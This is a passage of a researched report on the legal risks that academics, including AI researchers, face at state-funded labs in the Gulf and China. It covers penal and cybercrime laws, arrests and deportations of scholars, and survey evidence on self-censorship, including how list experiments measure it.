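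The law has no exemption for academic research, and Article 60 makes committing an offence in the course of one's job an aggravating circumstance. Under Article 58, managers who knew about an employee's offence can face the same penalties if their own neglect of duty contributed to it. A lab director therefore has a personal reason to stop a risky project, even if they think it is worthwhile.

The UAE government's general penal code, *Federal Law by Decree of 2021 Promulgating the Crimes and Penalties Law* (2021), goes further in places. Article 178 sets 3 to 15 years in prison for collecting information or statistics without authorisation in order to give them to a foreign organisation "whatever its name or form". Read literally, this could include a co-author's university. Article 179 lists some scientific information among the state's defence secrets, and disclosing such a secret carries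 life imprisonment. Insulting the president carries 15 to 25 years. Aletihad's *UAE Government issues Federal Decree-Law amending certain provisions* (2025) reported that the government amended the code in December 2025, so a candidate should ask a lawyer whether these articles have changed.

Qatar's penal code makes it a crime to criticise the emir, and its 2014 cybercrime law allows up to three years in prison for online content that "violates social values or principles", according to Human Rights Watch (2020). In 2020 the emir added Article 136 bis, which covers "false or biased" news published with intent to harm national interests or stir up public opinion. Amnesty International, which reviewed the text, says it applies to publication "domestically or abroad". Arab News' *Human Rights Watch condemns Qatar’s ‘fake news’ law* puts the maximum penalty at five years in prison and a fine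 of 100,000 riyals (about $27,000), doubled in wartime.

A newer Qatari offence could affect computer vision research. Pinsent Masons' *Qatar introduces stricter penalties for unauthorised photography under Cybercrime Law* describes a Cybercrime Law article from August 2025 that bans publishing pictures or video of people without their consent. A researcher who released a test set of faces filmed on a Doha street could face a year in prison.

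Saudi Arabia's Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 sets penalties of up to five years in prison and a fine of 3 million riyals ($800,000) for online material that harms public order, religious values or public morals. In China, Article 111 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to supply state secrets or "intelligence" to anyone abroad, and the Data Security Law of 2021 adds fines of up to 10 million yuan for sending "important data" out of the country without the required review. A researcher at a joint institute in Shenzhen might therefore need official approval to share a dataset with a colleague in California.

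| State | Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Acquiring or publishing confidential government data | 7 to 15 years and up to 3 million dirhams |
| UAE | Collecting information for a foreign organisation without authorisation | 3 to 15 years |
| UAE | Publishing material meant to damage the reputation of the state or its institutions | Up to 5 years and 500,000 dirhams |
| UAE | False news, or reports that contradict official ones | At least 1 year and 100,000 dirhams |
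| Qatar | False or biased news meant to harm national interests | Up to 5 years, 100,000 riyals, or both |
| Qatar | Publishing pictures of people without consent | Up to 1 year and 100,000 riyals |
| Saudi Arabia | Online material harmful to public order, religion or morals | Up to 5 years, 3 million riyals, or both |
| China | Supplying state secrets or intelligence abroad | Usually 5 to 10 years; life or death in the gravest cases |

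Read literally, these laws would make criminals of many academics who publish ordinary work on the Gulf or China, but prosecutors don't charge them all. In the UAE, Article 67 also lets prosecutors or a court settle charges over surveys, false news or damage to the state's reputation in exchange for a payment, though not charges over confidential government data. The text of the law shows how heavy a penalty could be, but a researcher needs to look at what has happened to other academics to judge how likely it is.

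### Entry bans, arrests and deportations

In February 2013, officials at Dubai airport turned back Kristian Coates Ulrichsen, a Gulf specialist at the London School of Economics. He was on his way to speak about Bahrain at a conference the school had organised with the American University of Sharjah. The UAE's foreign ministry objected to his views on Bahrain's monarchy. The school cancelled the conference. New York University (NYU) has not responded as strongly to any of the cases below, but a university loses much less by giving up a conference than by giving up a campus.

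In 2015 the UAE barred Andrew Ross, an NYU professor who had studied the migrant workers building Abu Dhabi's museums and campuses and had campaigned on their behalf. Airline staff stopped him from boarding his flight, and the authorities cited "security reasons". *NYU Prof at United Arab Emirates Campus Barred from Country After Criticism*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, quotes Ross as saying that a car with tinted windows had followed his team around the labour camps on his previous visit. He also said that a private investigator had since been phoning his academic acquaintances. NYU's spokesman, John Beckman, replied that the government, not the university, controls visas.

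Technical researchers have had trouble too. That same month the UAE arrested John Schueller, an engineering professor at the University of Florida, after he photographed buildings in Abu Dhabi. His research does not seem to have been the reason.

The best-known visa refusal came in 2017, when the UAE interior ministry denied a security clearance to Mohamad Bazzi, who teaches journalism at NYU. Bazzi had taught a short course in Abu Dhabi in the 2011–12 academic year. NYU administrators had advised him to go as a "consultant" for that course, which let him avoid stating his religion, according to *Lack of Academic Freedom Plagues NYU Abu Dhabi* (2017) in NYU's student newspaper, Washington Square News. The 2017 clearance required him to state it, and he believes he was refused because of his Lebanese Shia background. Several unnamed sources told the newspaper that the UAE had refused a second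 NYU professor because he was Shia.

If Bazzi is right, choosing a cautious topic would not have helped him. Refusals of this kind change who works at a lab, even if nobody there censors anything.

Kristina Bogos, an NYU graduate, had a problem closer to the postdoc's. She had studied labour conditions in Abu Dhabi, and when she later travelled to Qatar for her master's research, she could not enter. She believes her earlier work put her on a blacklist shared by the Gulf states, and Washington Square News reported that a US State Department official had confirmed this in an email. A researcher banned by one Gulf country may therefore be unable to do fieldwork in others.

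Beckman told the newspaper that NYU pursues refusals "through the relevant channels", but gave no details. A former student journalist from the Abu Dhabi campus complained in the comments that the reporters hadn't spoken to anyone there. Bazzi himself thought the campus was still a strong positive "on balance".

The UAE arrested Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student at Durham University, during a research trip in 2018. The authorities kept him in solitary confinement for months, and a court sentenced him to life in prison for spying. The UAE pardoned him after a public campaign but maintained that he was a spy. FIRE's *University of Cambridge planning massive deal with the UAE* calls the charges falsified, and Durham said it had no reason to think he had been doing anything but legitimate research.

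Three years later, Cambridge was negotiating a £400 million partnership with the UAE. In internal papers, the university acknowledged the country's "recent treatment of U.K. researchers" and promised enough support to prepare staff before they went. Hedges told a student newspaper that this promise was "legitimizing the self-repression" of Cambridge academics. He had a point, since staff who are briefed on how to stay safe mostly learn what not to say, but sending them without a briefing would hardly be better for them.

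The most recent cases at NYU Abu Dhabi concern speech about Gaza. Times Higher Education's *Scholars blast NYU Abu Dhabi ‘crackdown’ on Palestinian support* (2024) describes reports that the UAE had detained, interrogated and deported some students and staff for expressing solidarity with Palestinians. The article gives no names, total or legal basis. NYU neither confirmed nor denied the deportations. A spokesman said that no students or staff were "immune from local laws", that NYU had no authority over immigration or police decisions, and that it clearly and repeatedly advised people about the boundaries.

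Paula Chakravartty, an NYU professor and an officer of its professors' association, thought NYU was using the threat of state sanctions to shut down discussion "proactively". The association also accused the campus of restricting vigils, teach-ins, banners and social media posts. If these claims are right, a researcher there might have to worry about her employer as well as the police, and couldn't easily tell which had set a given limit.

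These cases are a poor basis for estimating risk. People who quietly lose a permit and want to work in the region again have good reason not to tell a journalist, and the many academics who publish without trouble don't make the news. None of the people named above worked on AI, but Ross and Bogos studied migrant labour, and the postdoc would in effect be doing the same if she asked whether police cameras misidentify migrants.

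### The 2026 Iran war

After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026 and Iran attacked the Gulf, Gulf governments began arresting people for what they posted. Amnesty International counted more than 1,000 arrests across the region (*Gulf states*, 2026). Qatar announced 313 in ten days, and the UAE at least 375 in about five weeks. Many of those arrested had filmed or shared footage of missile strikes. The UAE accused people over real footage as well as fabricated footage, so accuracy was no defence.

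Saudi Arabia announced no arrests, but Amnesty found that the country had detained at least three foreigners over posts about the war. So when a government announces no arrests, that is weak evidence that there were none.

Across the whole population, the risk was roughly one in 10,000 in Qatar and one in 30,000 in the UAE, far below the 2% at which the postdoc in the earlier model gave up her project. The rate among people who posted about the strikes must have been much higher, but nobody has published how many did. None of the cases that Amnesty describes in detail involved a university researcher.

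The war also raised the possible penalties under existing laws. The UAE's cybercrime law doubles the minimum sentence for false news to two years during a crisis or emergency. Qatar's Article 136 bis also doubles the penalty in wartime. Kuwait passed new laws, including one with up to ten years in prison for "false rumours" about the military.

Some of these restrictions may outlast the fighting. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Press crackdowns in Gulf spike following Iran war, risk becoming permanent* (2026) quotes an analyst who thinks the Gulf monarchies used the war to expand their repression. In September a UAE minister was still describing false news as a wartime security threat and warning that AI could make it worse (Al Shouk, *Fake news treated as security threat during Iran war, says UAE minister*, 2026). In October an official campaign reminded residents that online insults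 can lead to jail and fines of up to 500,000 dirhams (Emirates 24|7, *UAE warns online insults and defamation can lead to fines*, 2026). But that penalty dates from the 2021 law, so the campaign continues existing policy more than it adds a new restriction.

Campuses closed for a different reason, physical danger. NYU Abu Dhabi moved its classes online in March after a nearby missile strike and shut completely at the end of the month, when Iran threatened to hit American universities. It began to reopen in April, and most visitors had to state on a form which building they wanted to enter and why, according to Washington Square News (2026). People at Education City in Doha were under orders to shelter indoors. The president of MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, told Semafor that some students left for a few weeks and then came back (*Life returning to normal at Abu Dhabi AI university, president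 says*, 2026).

### Who has the most to lose

People who publish the same paper can face very different risks. The penalty a foreign employee is most likely to face is losing her right to stay in the country. Under the UAE penal code, a court must deport a foreigner it imprisons for a serious crime, and may deport one convicted of a lesser crime. The code exempts a citizen's foreign spouse, parent or child from deportation, unless the offence is against state security. The cybercrime law classes most of the offences described above as state security offences, including false news and damage to the state's reputation. An employee who relies on her marriage to a citizen for protection could therefore still be deported.

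Her nationality matters too. A public campaign in Britain supported Hedges. A postdoc from a country with little influence in Abu Dhabi, or whose government depends on the money its workers send home from the Gulf, probably couldn't expect the same support.

A citizen of the host state has no foreign embassy to call and usually no other country to go to. Nasser bin Ghaith, an Emirati economist who had lectured at the Sorbonne's Abu Dhabi campus, went to prison for political expression in 2015 and was still there six years later, long after Hedges had gone home. Some Gulf states can also revoke a person's citizenship. In April 2026 Kuwait stripped more than 1,200 people of their nationality in one decree, without giving reasons, and Bahrain did the same to 69 people along with their families. Amnesty describes a Bahraini man who reposted a video of an attack, deleted it after about three hours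 and signed a loyalty pledge. He and a relative still lost their nationality. Two people living in Kuwait told Amnesty that such decisions were deterring others from speaking.

Students on a state scholarship may depend on one government for their tuition, living costs and future job. This report has no documented case of a state withdrawing a scholarship over someone's research, so that risk is inferred from the state's control of the money. A student should find out whether she would have to repay a lost scholarship, because a debt of several years' fees could deter her as much as a fine. Foreign students can also lose their visas, and Chakravartty described an "intense" level of fear on the Abu Dhabi campus for this reason.

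Visitors usually risk only a wasted journey, which is all the visiting professor could lose in the earlier model. But Hedges was also a visitor. If a visitor sees even a small chance of months in solitary confinement, that risk could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

A co-author who lives abroad is still at some risk. The UAE's cybercrime law applies to acts committed in other countries if they affect the state's interests or harm one of its residents, or if the offender is later found in the UAE. Her relatives can suffer even if she never travels. In May 2026 Kuwait revoked the nationality of the father of Fawaz Al-Kathiri, a critic who lives in Britain and had posted videos about the wartime arrests. Kuwait gave no reason in the decree, so the link to the videos is an inference, though a fairly strong one. A researcher in London with parents in the Gulf may therefore ask to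 take her name off a paper that she would have signed if they lived in Britain.

### In the classroom, around campus and online

Teaching seems to have the most protection. NYU said in 2024 that its courses continued to cover the Israeli-Palestinian conflict without interference. Georgetown University in Qatar's *Inside Georgetown Qatar classrooms as war reshaped teaching in real time* describes a course on deserts that turned into a discussion of the ongoing war. Both accounts come from the universities themselves, but they are consistent with the cases above, in which nobody got into trouble over a lesson.

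The protection weakens outside scheduled classes, even on campus. NYU Abu Dhabi banned keffiyehs, the scarves associated with support for Palestinians, at its 2024 graduation. The vigils and teach-ins in the professors' association's complaint were also campus events. Bazzi, who had once heard the campus described as an "academic bubble", told Times Higher Education that the idea of keeping it separate from the country's security policy was "absurd".

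A researcher's legal risk changes most when she goes online, because most of the UAE offences described here require the use of a computer network or other information technology. A remark in a closed seminar room falls outside these offences, although the penal code still applies. The same remark in a video class may be covered, so when teaching moved online because of the war, classroom discussion came under a harsher law. Publishing now happens online too, through preprints, code repositories and posts advertising the paper, so a researcher who can safely discuss camera errors with her students may still be taking a risk if she uploads the results.

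She should also assume that somebody could read her messages. Washington Square News reported in 2017 that the UAE government monitored the internet heavily, though it gave no details, and that a block on Al Jazeera's website had affected people at NYU Abu Dhabi. During the war, UAE police reportedly went door to door inspecting phones in areas hit by drones. In Saudi Arabia, officials searched the phone of a worker who had shared photographs of a damaged petrochemical complex, then deleted them almost at once. These searches were about pictures of the war, but such a search can also turn up a draft paper or a chat with a co-author.

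Hiding from surveillance can add to the legal risk. Under Article 10 of the UAE's cybercrime law, anyone who disguises an internet address to commit a crime or prevent its detection faces prison, a fine of 500,000 to 2 million dirhams, or both. If the postdoc ran her unlicensed survey through a virtual private network, which hides a user's address, she might commit a second offence.

### Questions to ask before accepting a post

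A candidate can ask the head of the lab and the university's lawyers most of these questions before she signs anything. She should be wary of a manager who says there is nothing to worry about. A manager who can describe a past refusal or arrest, and how the university responded, has at least thought about the problem.

| Question | Answer that should worry her |
|---|---|
| Has the state refused entry to, detained or deported anyone from here in the past ten years? What did the university do? | "That has never come up," at a campus with published cases |
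| If I lose my residence permit, do I keep my job and salary somewhere else? For how long? | The job ends with the permit |
| Who would pay for a criminal lawyer, and who would call my embassy? | "We can't get involved in legal matters" |
| Who approves the use of government data, and does the approval cover publication? | A friendly official has agreed by phone |
| Do my surveys need a state permit, and who applies for it? | The ethics committee's approval is enough |
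| Who runs the email system and the campus network, and who can read my messages? | Nobody knows, or there is no written policy |
| Should I worry about things I posted or published before I came? | "Delete them before you apply for the visa" |
| Who here has published something the government disliked, and still works here? | Nobody can think of anyone |

A candidate who is advised to delete old posts may be wise to do so, but the advice should worry her because the person giving it expects the state to check them. She should also talk to people who have left both the lab and the country, since current staff could risk their own permits by answering frankly.

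## Weighing the evidence that researchers hold back

Former staff can tell a candidate about self-censorship at one lab, but finding out how common it is requires asking many researchers the same questions. None of the studies below did that with AI researchers. They cover American institutes in China, scholars who study China or the Middle East, and academics working in the Gulf and Singapore. Most of them rely on self-reports, and people may prefer to hide that they censor themselves.

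### American institutes in China

The nearest thing to an outside inspection is *U.S. Universities in China Emphasize Academic Freedom but Face Internet Censorship* (2016), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress. GAO reviewed 12 American universities, including Duke, New York University and Carnegie Mellon, that ran degree-granting institutes with Chinese partners. Most had received land, buildings or the use of a campus from their partners or from local governments. One was promised about $240 million for construction, and its partners also paid the staff. GAO couldn't work out what share of each budget came from the Chinese state, so the review can't show whether institutes with more state money were more cautious.

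GAO first read the contracts and handbooks. Six universities had wording that protected academic freedom, and three others promised to follow American academic standards. One university's faculty handbook protected academic freedom but also encouraged self-censorship to avoid discipline from outside. One agreement didn't mention academic freedom at all, and one university supplied no documents.

The wording of the universities' documents did not always match conditions on campus. Only five of the 12 universities had uncensored internet access. GAO visited one whose documents suggested that it would provide such access and found that it did not. A lecturer at a university with censored internet sometimes asked people outside mainland China to do online research for her. At one of the universities with uncensored access, the government required administrators to keep records of the sites that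 staff visited, though no official had yet asked to see them.

GAO also interviewed more than 130 faculty and students from seven of the universities, who generally said that nobody had restricted their academic freedom. Faculty said they could teach or study whatever they chose, and one said he and his colleagues had raised sensitive subjects in class to see whether anyone would complain. Several faculty who had taught at ordinary Chinese universities said that people there could not talk as freely.

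Yet people from more than half of the 12 universities gave examples of self-censorship. One professor believed he should not discuss Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed protests in 1989. Some students avoided politics because they didn't want to argue with their Chinese classmates. Others avoided a topic on a teacher's advice, which is closer to following an instruction than to self-censorship. Nearly all the examples concern teaching, but several faculty members pointed out that researchers could lose their visas for publishing on certain topics.

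### How people can feel free and still hold back

These two findings are consistent. "More than half of the universities" is a count of universities, not people, so one cautious professor at each of seven institutes would be enough to produce it.

GAO defined academic freedom as the ability to teach or study what one chooses, ask any question and speak freely in the classroom. By this definition, a lecturer who decides to leave out Taiwan still has academic freedom, and can truthfully say that nobody has restricted her. She may also be comparing the institute with a nearby Chinese university rather than with Duke's campus in North Carolina.

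How freely people could express themselves also depended on where they were. One teacher took her class to a coffee shop next to the campus and found that the public setting stifled the discussion. Sarah McLaughlin similarly argues, in a book excerpt published by Reason, that a student may be able to write something in an exam paper that she could not say as freely "in the public quad".

GAO's interviews also left out many of the people with the most to lose. US citizens made up about 60% of the institutes' faculty, but more than 30 of the 35 or so faculty members GAO interviewed. More than 90% of the students were Chinese, but only about half of those GAO interviewed on the campuses were. All the interviews were in English. Faculty at several universities believed that some Chinese students were in class to report on what others said, so a Chinese student had good reason to be careful with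 an American government investigator too.

GAO tried to visit seven campuses and was able to visit five. A Chinese partner university turned down one visit and a provincial education ministry turned down the other. The two campuses it didn't visit were probably under tighter control than average, though this is a guess.

Conditions were better at the three universities whose institutes had independent legal status in China. They had purpose-built campuses some distance from the Chinese partner, managed their own daily affairs, had uncensored internet access and invited outside speakers on subjects such as Taiwan. At one of the other nine, Chinese administrators required speakers to submit public speeches in advance. Another advertised its events on a physical notice board because emails could be intercepted.

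Three cases can't establish that legal status makes people freer, and GAO claimed only a possible correlation. Administrators at the three universities said they had bargained hard when they set up the institutes and would have left if their conditions had not been met. That bargaining power could explain both the legal status and the freedom. Someone assessing a lab would therefore learn more from who runs its network and approves its speakers than from its legal form.

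### Surveys of China scholars

*Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2019) was the first systematic attempt to count how often researchers change their work for political reasons. In May 2018, Greitens and Truex emailed a survey to 1,967 social scientists who study China but work outside the mainland, mostly in North America and Western Europe, and 562 completed it.

Serious trouble was rare. In the previous ten years, Chinese authorities had called in about 9% of respondents for an interview, which people in the field call being "invited to tea". About 5% had had difficulty getting a visa, and 2% thought they were on a blacklist. Yet 67% believed their research was sensitive, even though 68% had received no direct indication of this from the government. "You never know where the border is," one wrote. This fits the earlier model, in which vague limits deter more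 research than clear ones.

At some point in their careers, 15.5% of the scholars had abandoned a project because it was sensitive, and 23.7% had shifted a project's focus away from its most sensitive parts. Almost half had described a project differently when in China. Junior scholars were somewhat more cautious than senior ones, even though they had had fewer years in which to abandon a project. Women and Chinese citizens were also slightly more likely to shift a project's focus or describe it differently.

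Many of these scholars said they held back because the Chinese colleagues and interviewees who had helped them would be punished for the scholars' mistakes. This is still self-censorship in the sense used here, because they feared a penalty, but calling it cowardice would be unfair. Respondents agreed that changing a finding to please the Chinese authorities was wrong. They disagreed about whether a scholar who declines to write a critical newspaper article is censoring herself.

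Only 20% of these researchers rated political pressure from China as very important to their research and publications, compared with 41% for tenure and promotion and 35% for funding. A researcher who drops a topic may well be doing so for career reasons rather than because of pressure from China.

Greitens and Truex also suggest that a milder penalty can do more to keep people quiet than a harsher one. A scholar whom China has permanently banned may feel she has nothing to lose by criticising it, while one who was refused a visa may be more careful so that she gets the next one. A state that wants scholars to be cautious would then do better to keep renewing short permits than to expel people.

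Seven years later, Ito, Lim and colleagues asked China scholars in Japan many of the same questions in *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (2026). Of 574 people, 362 gave valid answers, a much higher response rate. Among those respondents, 10.5% had abandoned a project or publication because of its sensitivity, and 13.8% had changed their focus or methods.

The lower figures don't show that conditions in China had improved. Almost half of the Japanese sample worked in history, literature or philosophy, and scholars of literature and philosophy reported much less trouble than social scientists. Response rates also make the surveys hard to compare. The true share among everyone contacted for the 2018 survey would be 4% if none of the people who ignored it had ever abandoned a project, and 76% if all of them had. The same calculation for Japan gives 7% to 44%. Neither extreme is plausible,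 but the ranges overlap so much that the gap between 15.5% and 10.5% could easily come from who chose to reply.

The Japanese survey has better evidence on how one person's punishment affects others. Between 2013 and 2024, Japanese media reported several cases in which China scholars from Japanese institutions disappeared or were detained while visiting China. Only 3% of respondents had themselves faced physical threats or a short detention, but 32% said the publicised cases had influenced their choice of topic at least somewhat. Respondents who had met obstacles in their own research were the most likely to take precautions. This may be partly because people who study sensitive topics meet more obstacles and would take more precautions anyway.

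Among respondents who supervised graduate students, 43.2% had considered political sensitivity when advising on topics or had encouraged a student to reconsider one. The figure was above 55% in political science and law and in sociology and anthropology, and even in literature it was 24%. Some of this is ordinary care for students who plan to return to China. But a student whose supervisor steers her to a safe topic in her first month may never learn she had another option, so she would have nothing to report in a survey.

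Both surveys covered people whose universities are mostly in democracies and who don't depend on China for a salary. The Chinese state could deny them visas or access to archives, and some also had family or colleagues in China. A researcher at a lab funded by an authoritarian state could also lose her job and her home, so she might drop more projects. But she might drop fewer if the people who accept such jobs seldom want to study sensitive topics.

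### The Gulf, the Arab region and Singapore

The evidence on academics who do work for such governments is much thinner. Romanowski and Nasser (2010), in *Faculty perceptions of academic freedom at a GCC university*, used interviews, a questionnaire and their own experience to study one national university in the Gulf. They concluded that its faculty "often engage in self censorship" and had contradictory ideas of what academic freedom means. That conclusion doesn't quantify how common self-censorship was, and the study didn't cover branch campuses of foreign universities. It is also 16 years old.

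*Faculty Members' Perceptions of Academic Freedom at Saudi Universities* covered 93 full-time teachers at eight public universities. Most said their university had no policy on academic freedom. A researcher without a written policy has less to cite when a manager asks her to drop something, though this finding doesn't measure self-censorship.

The widest regional survey came from Al-Fanar Media, which covers Arab higher education, and Scholars at Risk, a network based at New York University. The two organisations wanted to measure the limits academics impose on themselves for fear of reprisals, according to Al-Fanar Media's *Self-Censorship in Arab Higher Education*. Their main finding, summarised in Al-Fanar Media's *Academic Freedom*, was that Arab professors "routinely practice self-censorship".

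The survey announced on Jadaliyya is good evidence that some academics in the region self-censor, but it can't be used to estimate what share do because of how it recruited participants. The announcement invited any professor, researcher, lecturer or student in or from the region to take part, and asked readers everywhere to email the link to colleagues. It also said that the survey was about academic self-censorship and would help to combat its causes. People with experiences of self-censorship to report were surely more likely to respond.

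*Constructions of Academic Freedom* (Kiwan, 2024) draws on interviews with academics in Lebanon, the UAE, Britain and the United States, and those with staff at branch campuses in the UAE help explain how people come to accept limits. A medical researcher in Dubai said foreigners make "psychological contracts" when they take a job in the Gulf, and thought that giving up complete academic freedom was perhaps one of them. Kiwan adds that staff handbooks in the UAE typically treat academic freedom as a matter of personal responsibility and of understanding local culture and law.

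This researcher works in a technical field, so the remark may be closer to an AI researcher's position than anything from a China historian. It is one person's view, but it suggests why surveys could miss the problem. Someone who regards the limits as part of the deal may not think of them as restrictions, and so may not report them.

Other interviews concern careers more than politics. A study of 14 academics who had moved from British universities to their UAE campuses found that such staff risked "losing their autonomy", Times Higher Education reported. That could mean interference from a manager in Britain as easily as fear of the Emirati police.

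Singapore, which rating bodies place near the line between autocracy and democracy, has a more precise survey. *Groundbreaking Singapore academic freedom survey finds constraints*, in Times Higher Education, reports that 16% of academics said they could not freely choose the field and general direction of their research. Academics with politically sensitive subjects were 1.5 to 3.5 times as likely as others to feel constrained. Most academics with less sensitive subjects felt free, as one would expect if the limits affect only a few subjects.

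FIRE reports that among academics who felt constrained in their research, 60% had received explicit signals from a supervisor that certain topics would be politically unwelcome. An investigator could therefore ask what those supervisors said.

### Branch campuses with few visible restrictions

The broadest contrary evidence comes from a University at Albany research team that studies universities' foreign branch campuses. The team visited more than 50 of them, including some in the UAE, Qatar, China, Singapore and Malaysia. Kevin Kinser, a team member, wrote around 2015 that they had found "little evidence for restrictions on academic freedom on the campuses themselves" and that people there could usually debate subjects that might be off limits elsewhere in the country. His article, which The Good Men Project reposted, closely matches what GAO's interviewees said about China.

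These findings deserve weight because the team saw far more campuses than anyone else discussed here, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear governs everything on a state-funded campus. Wilkins and Annabi (2023), in *Academic careers in transnational higher education*, also found a mixed picture. Staff at offshore campuses listed a lack of academic freedom among the common drawbacks of the job, but they also reported greater autonomy at work, and almost three quarters thought an attractive career there was possible.

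Kinser nevertheless saw two limits. Academic freedom ended "at the campus gate", as GAO's teacher found in the coffee shop, and some subjects were absent. The team knew of no scholar of queer studies teaching in Malaysia or Singapore, and the most common subject on branch campuses was business. Faculty said academic freedom never came up because their work wasn't controversial.

The staff who said they felt free were probably telling the truth. Many engineers at a Gulf university could presumably say the same, and nobody should count them as victims. But a visitor can only interview people the university has hired. If it never opens a department that would trouble its host state, its staff can be perfectly free within the subjects that remain. In that case, agenda-setting has limited the research, and interviews about fear will not detect it.

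### Self-censorship in democracies

Academics in democracies also hold back, in large numbers on some topics. The Middle East Scholar Barometer regularly polls academics who study the region, and its 2026 round had 641 respondents. The University of Maryland's *On the Iran War, a Deep Disconnect Between Experts and Policymakers* reports that 77% of those based in the United States said they censored themselves when speaking professionally about the Middle East. Of the scholars who did so, 81% worried most about criticising Israel and 11% about criticising the Palestinians.

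The war with Iran began on 28 February, partway through this round of the survey, which ran from 19 February to 11 March. Among respondents who answered before the war, 17% felt the need to censor themselves on Iran, compared with 33% of those who answered after it began. The later respondents may have differed in other ways, but their answers to many other questions were similar to the earlier ones, so the war is the most likely cause. A survey of a Gulf campus could presumably also produce quite different results if repeated two months later.

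Fear of the state also leads some scholars in the United States to self-censor. Lynch and Telhami (2025), in *Academic Self-Censorship Under Trump*, found that the share of self-censoring scholars who cited legal restrictions had risen from 14% to 30%. In the same poll, 43% of US-based scholars had personally experienced new pressure or restrictions from their institutions related to the Gaza war.

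*German Academia after October 7* (Grimm, 2025) reports a survey about academic life in Germany after October 2023, in which 76% of respondents exercised some restraint, especially when talking about Israel. According to AlphaGalileo, people held back most at public events (81%), less in the media (54%) and least within their own department (42%).

These figures are not comparable with the 15.5% of China scholars who had abandoned a project, so they do not show that American universities are five times worse. Greitens and Truex asked whether scholars had given up a piece of research. The Barometer measures whether scholars feel the need to censor themselves when speaking about a subject on which almost everyone expects an argument. The 2023 wording, as the University of Maryland describes it, covers any "academic or professional setting". Scholars can answer yes if they soften one sentence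 in a seminar, or if they fear a colleague's disapproval but not the loss of their job.

A survey of American faculty by Inside Higher Ed and the research firm Hanover is a closer match. According to The College Fix, 15% were not researching or publishing on topics they otherwise would have.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greitens and Truex | China scholars outside mainland China | Had abandoned a sensitive project | 15.5% |
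| Ito and colleagues | China scholars in Japan | Had abandoned a sensitive project or publication | 10.5% |
| Inside Higher Ed and Hanover | Faculty in the United States | Not researching or publishing on some topics | 15% |
| Singapore survey | Academics in Singapore | Not free to choose their research area | 16% |
| Middle East Scholar Barometer, 2026 | US-based scholars of the Middle East | Censor themselves when speaking professionally | 77% |
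| German survey | Academics in Germany | Some restraint, especially on Israel | 76% |

The figures were between 10% and 16% for questions about research and above 75% for questions about speech. The type of question seems to have affected the figures more than the country did. This does not show that authoritarian governments have no effect, because the groups differ in subject, seniority and dependence on the state. The figures also don't measure the severity of what people feared, which may be the loss of a grant or promotion for an American professor and prison for a professor in Abu Dhabi.

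Going by the table, if a survey of an Emirati AI lab found that 15% of researchers had dropped a topic, that alone would not be evidence that Emirati funding causes self-censorship, because an ordinary American university might produce the same figure. The survey would need a comparison group, such as researchers in the same field on the home campus, who answered the same questions in the same month.

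### Why people's own accounts can mislead

Several faculty members told GAO that nobody can really know how much self-censorship takes place. People may hold back without noticing, or notice and not admit it. It is also unclear what counts as self-censorship. One of the China scholars had stopped trying to do fieldwork in Xinjiang, partly to avoid endangering local people, and asked, "Is this self-censorship?" Others insisted that they never censored themselves but were careful with their words. Questions about specific acts, such as dropping a project or removing a co-author's name, avoid most of this confusion.

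People answer even a clear question honestly only if they trust whoever is asking. Greitens and Truex sent every scholar a unique link, which is a normal way to prevent duplicate answers but could worry someone who already feared surveillance. GAO offered some students an anonymous written form, and nearly 40 of them filled it in. GAO analysed their answers together with the interviews, but comparing the two could have tested whether students were franker on paper.

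Researchers sometimes try to get around respondents' reluctance by asking them about other people. In the 2018 survey, 70% agreed that self-censorship was a problem in the China field, far more than had abandoned a project themselves. In Singapore, 64% of the academics who did not feel censored said that interference and self-censorship existed in the system.

These figures could mean that people report self-censorship by colleagues but hide their own. They could also come from several respondents counting the same cases, which would make the figure for "people I know" high even if the actual rate is low. For example, if one academic in ten has dropped a project, and everyone knows 20 colleagues well enough to hear about it, then 88% will know at least one person who did.

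Researchers who left or never came are the hardest to count. Suppose 100 researchers would suit a new AI lab in the Gulf, and 20 of them want to study something its government dislikes. Fifteen of the 20 turn the job down. The other five join along with the remaining 80, but four of the five drop the idea after they arrive. If all 85 staff answered a survey honestly, fewer than 5% would report having abandoned a topic, but 19 of the 20 sensitive projects would not happen at the lab. The 15 who stayed away might do the work elsewhere, so the loss to the world would be smaller than the loss to the lab.

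A better survey would include former staff and people who declined an offer. The lab has both lists, though it may not want to share them. A study could also compare what people say with what they publish. Nina Leng and Elizabeth Plantan used interviews and more than 5,000 publications to study Chinese universities, as described in idw's *Disappearing Research* (2025).

### What a list experiment could add

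A list experiment lets people report sensitive behavior without revealing that they did it themselves. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have changed universities" and "I have missed a grant deadline". The other sees the same four and a fifth: "I have dropped a research idea because it was politically risky." Respondents in both groups report only how many of the statements are true for them, not which ones.

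Because respondents were assigned to the groups at random, the four harmless statements should be true equally often in both. Any difference between the groups' averages must then come from the fifth statement. If the first group averages 1.90 true statements and the second 2.05, the difference of 0.15 means that about 15% of people have dropped an idea. A respondent who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether she has dropped an idea, because no one can tell which three statements she means.

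Someone who answers "five" loses the protection by admitting every statement, so the harmless statements should rarely all be true of the same person. The method also works only if the extra statement doesn't change how people count the others. A frightened researcher might guess its purpose and report a low number to be safe, which would make self-censorship look rarer than it is.

The main drawback of a list experiment is that it is less precise than a direct question, because the harmless statements add random variation unrelated to censorship. With 562 respondents, the number in the 2018 survey, and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question. Reducing the list experiment's margin to 5 points would require more than 6,000 respondents.

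A list experiment is most useful alongside a direct question. If 15% of researchers admit to dropping an idea when asked openly, but the list experiment puts the figure near 40%, then some are probably hiding it, and other direct surveys in similar places are likely to underestimate it too. If the two figures are close, the direct answers become more credible. Neither method would detect people who hold back without noticing, or those who never took the job.

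In a single lab with 60 researchers, the experiment would have a margin of error of about 50 percentage points, which is too large to reveal much. It would have to cover many universities at once, for example by including all the AI researchers in the Gulf. Pooling the answers would also make it harder for any one government to trace worrying ones to a particular lab.

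## Working out which AI safety questions are at risk

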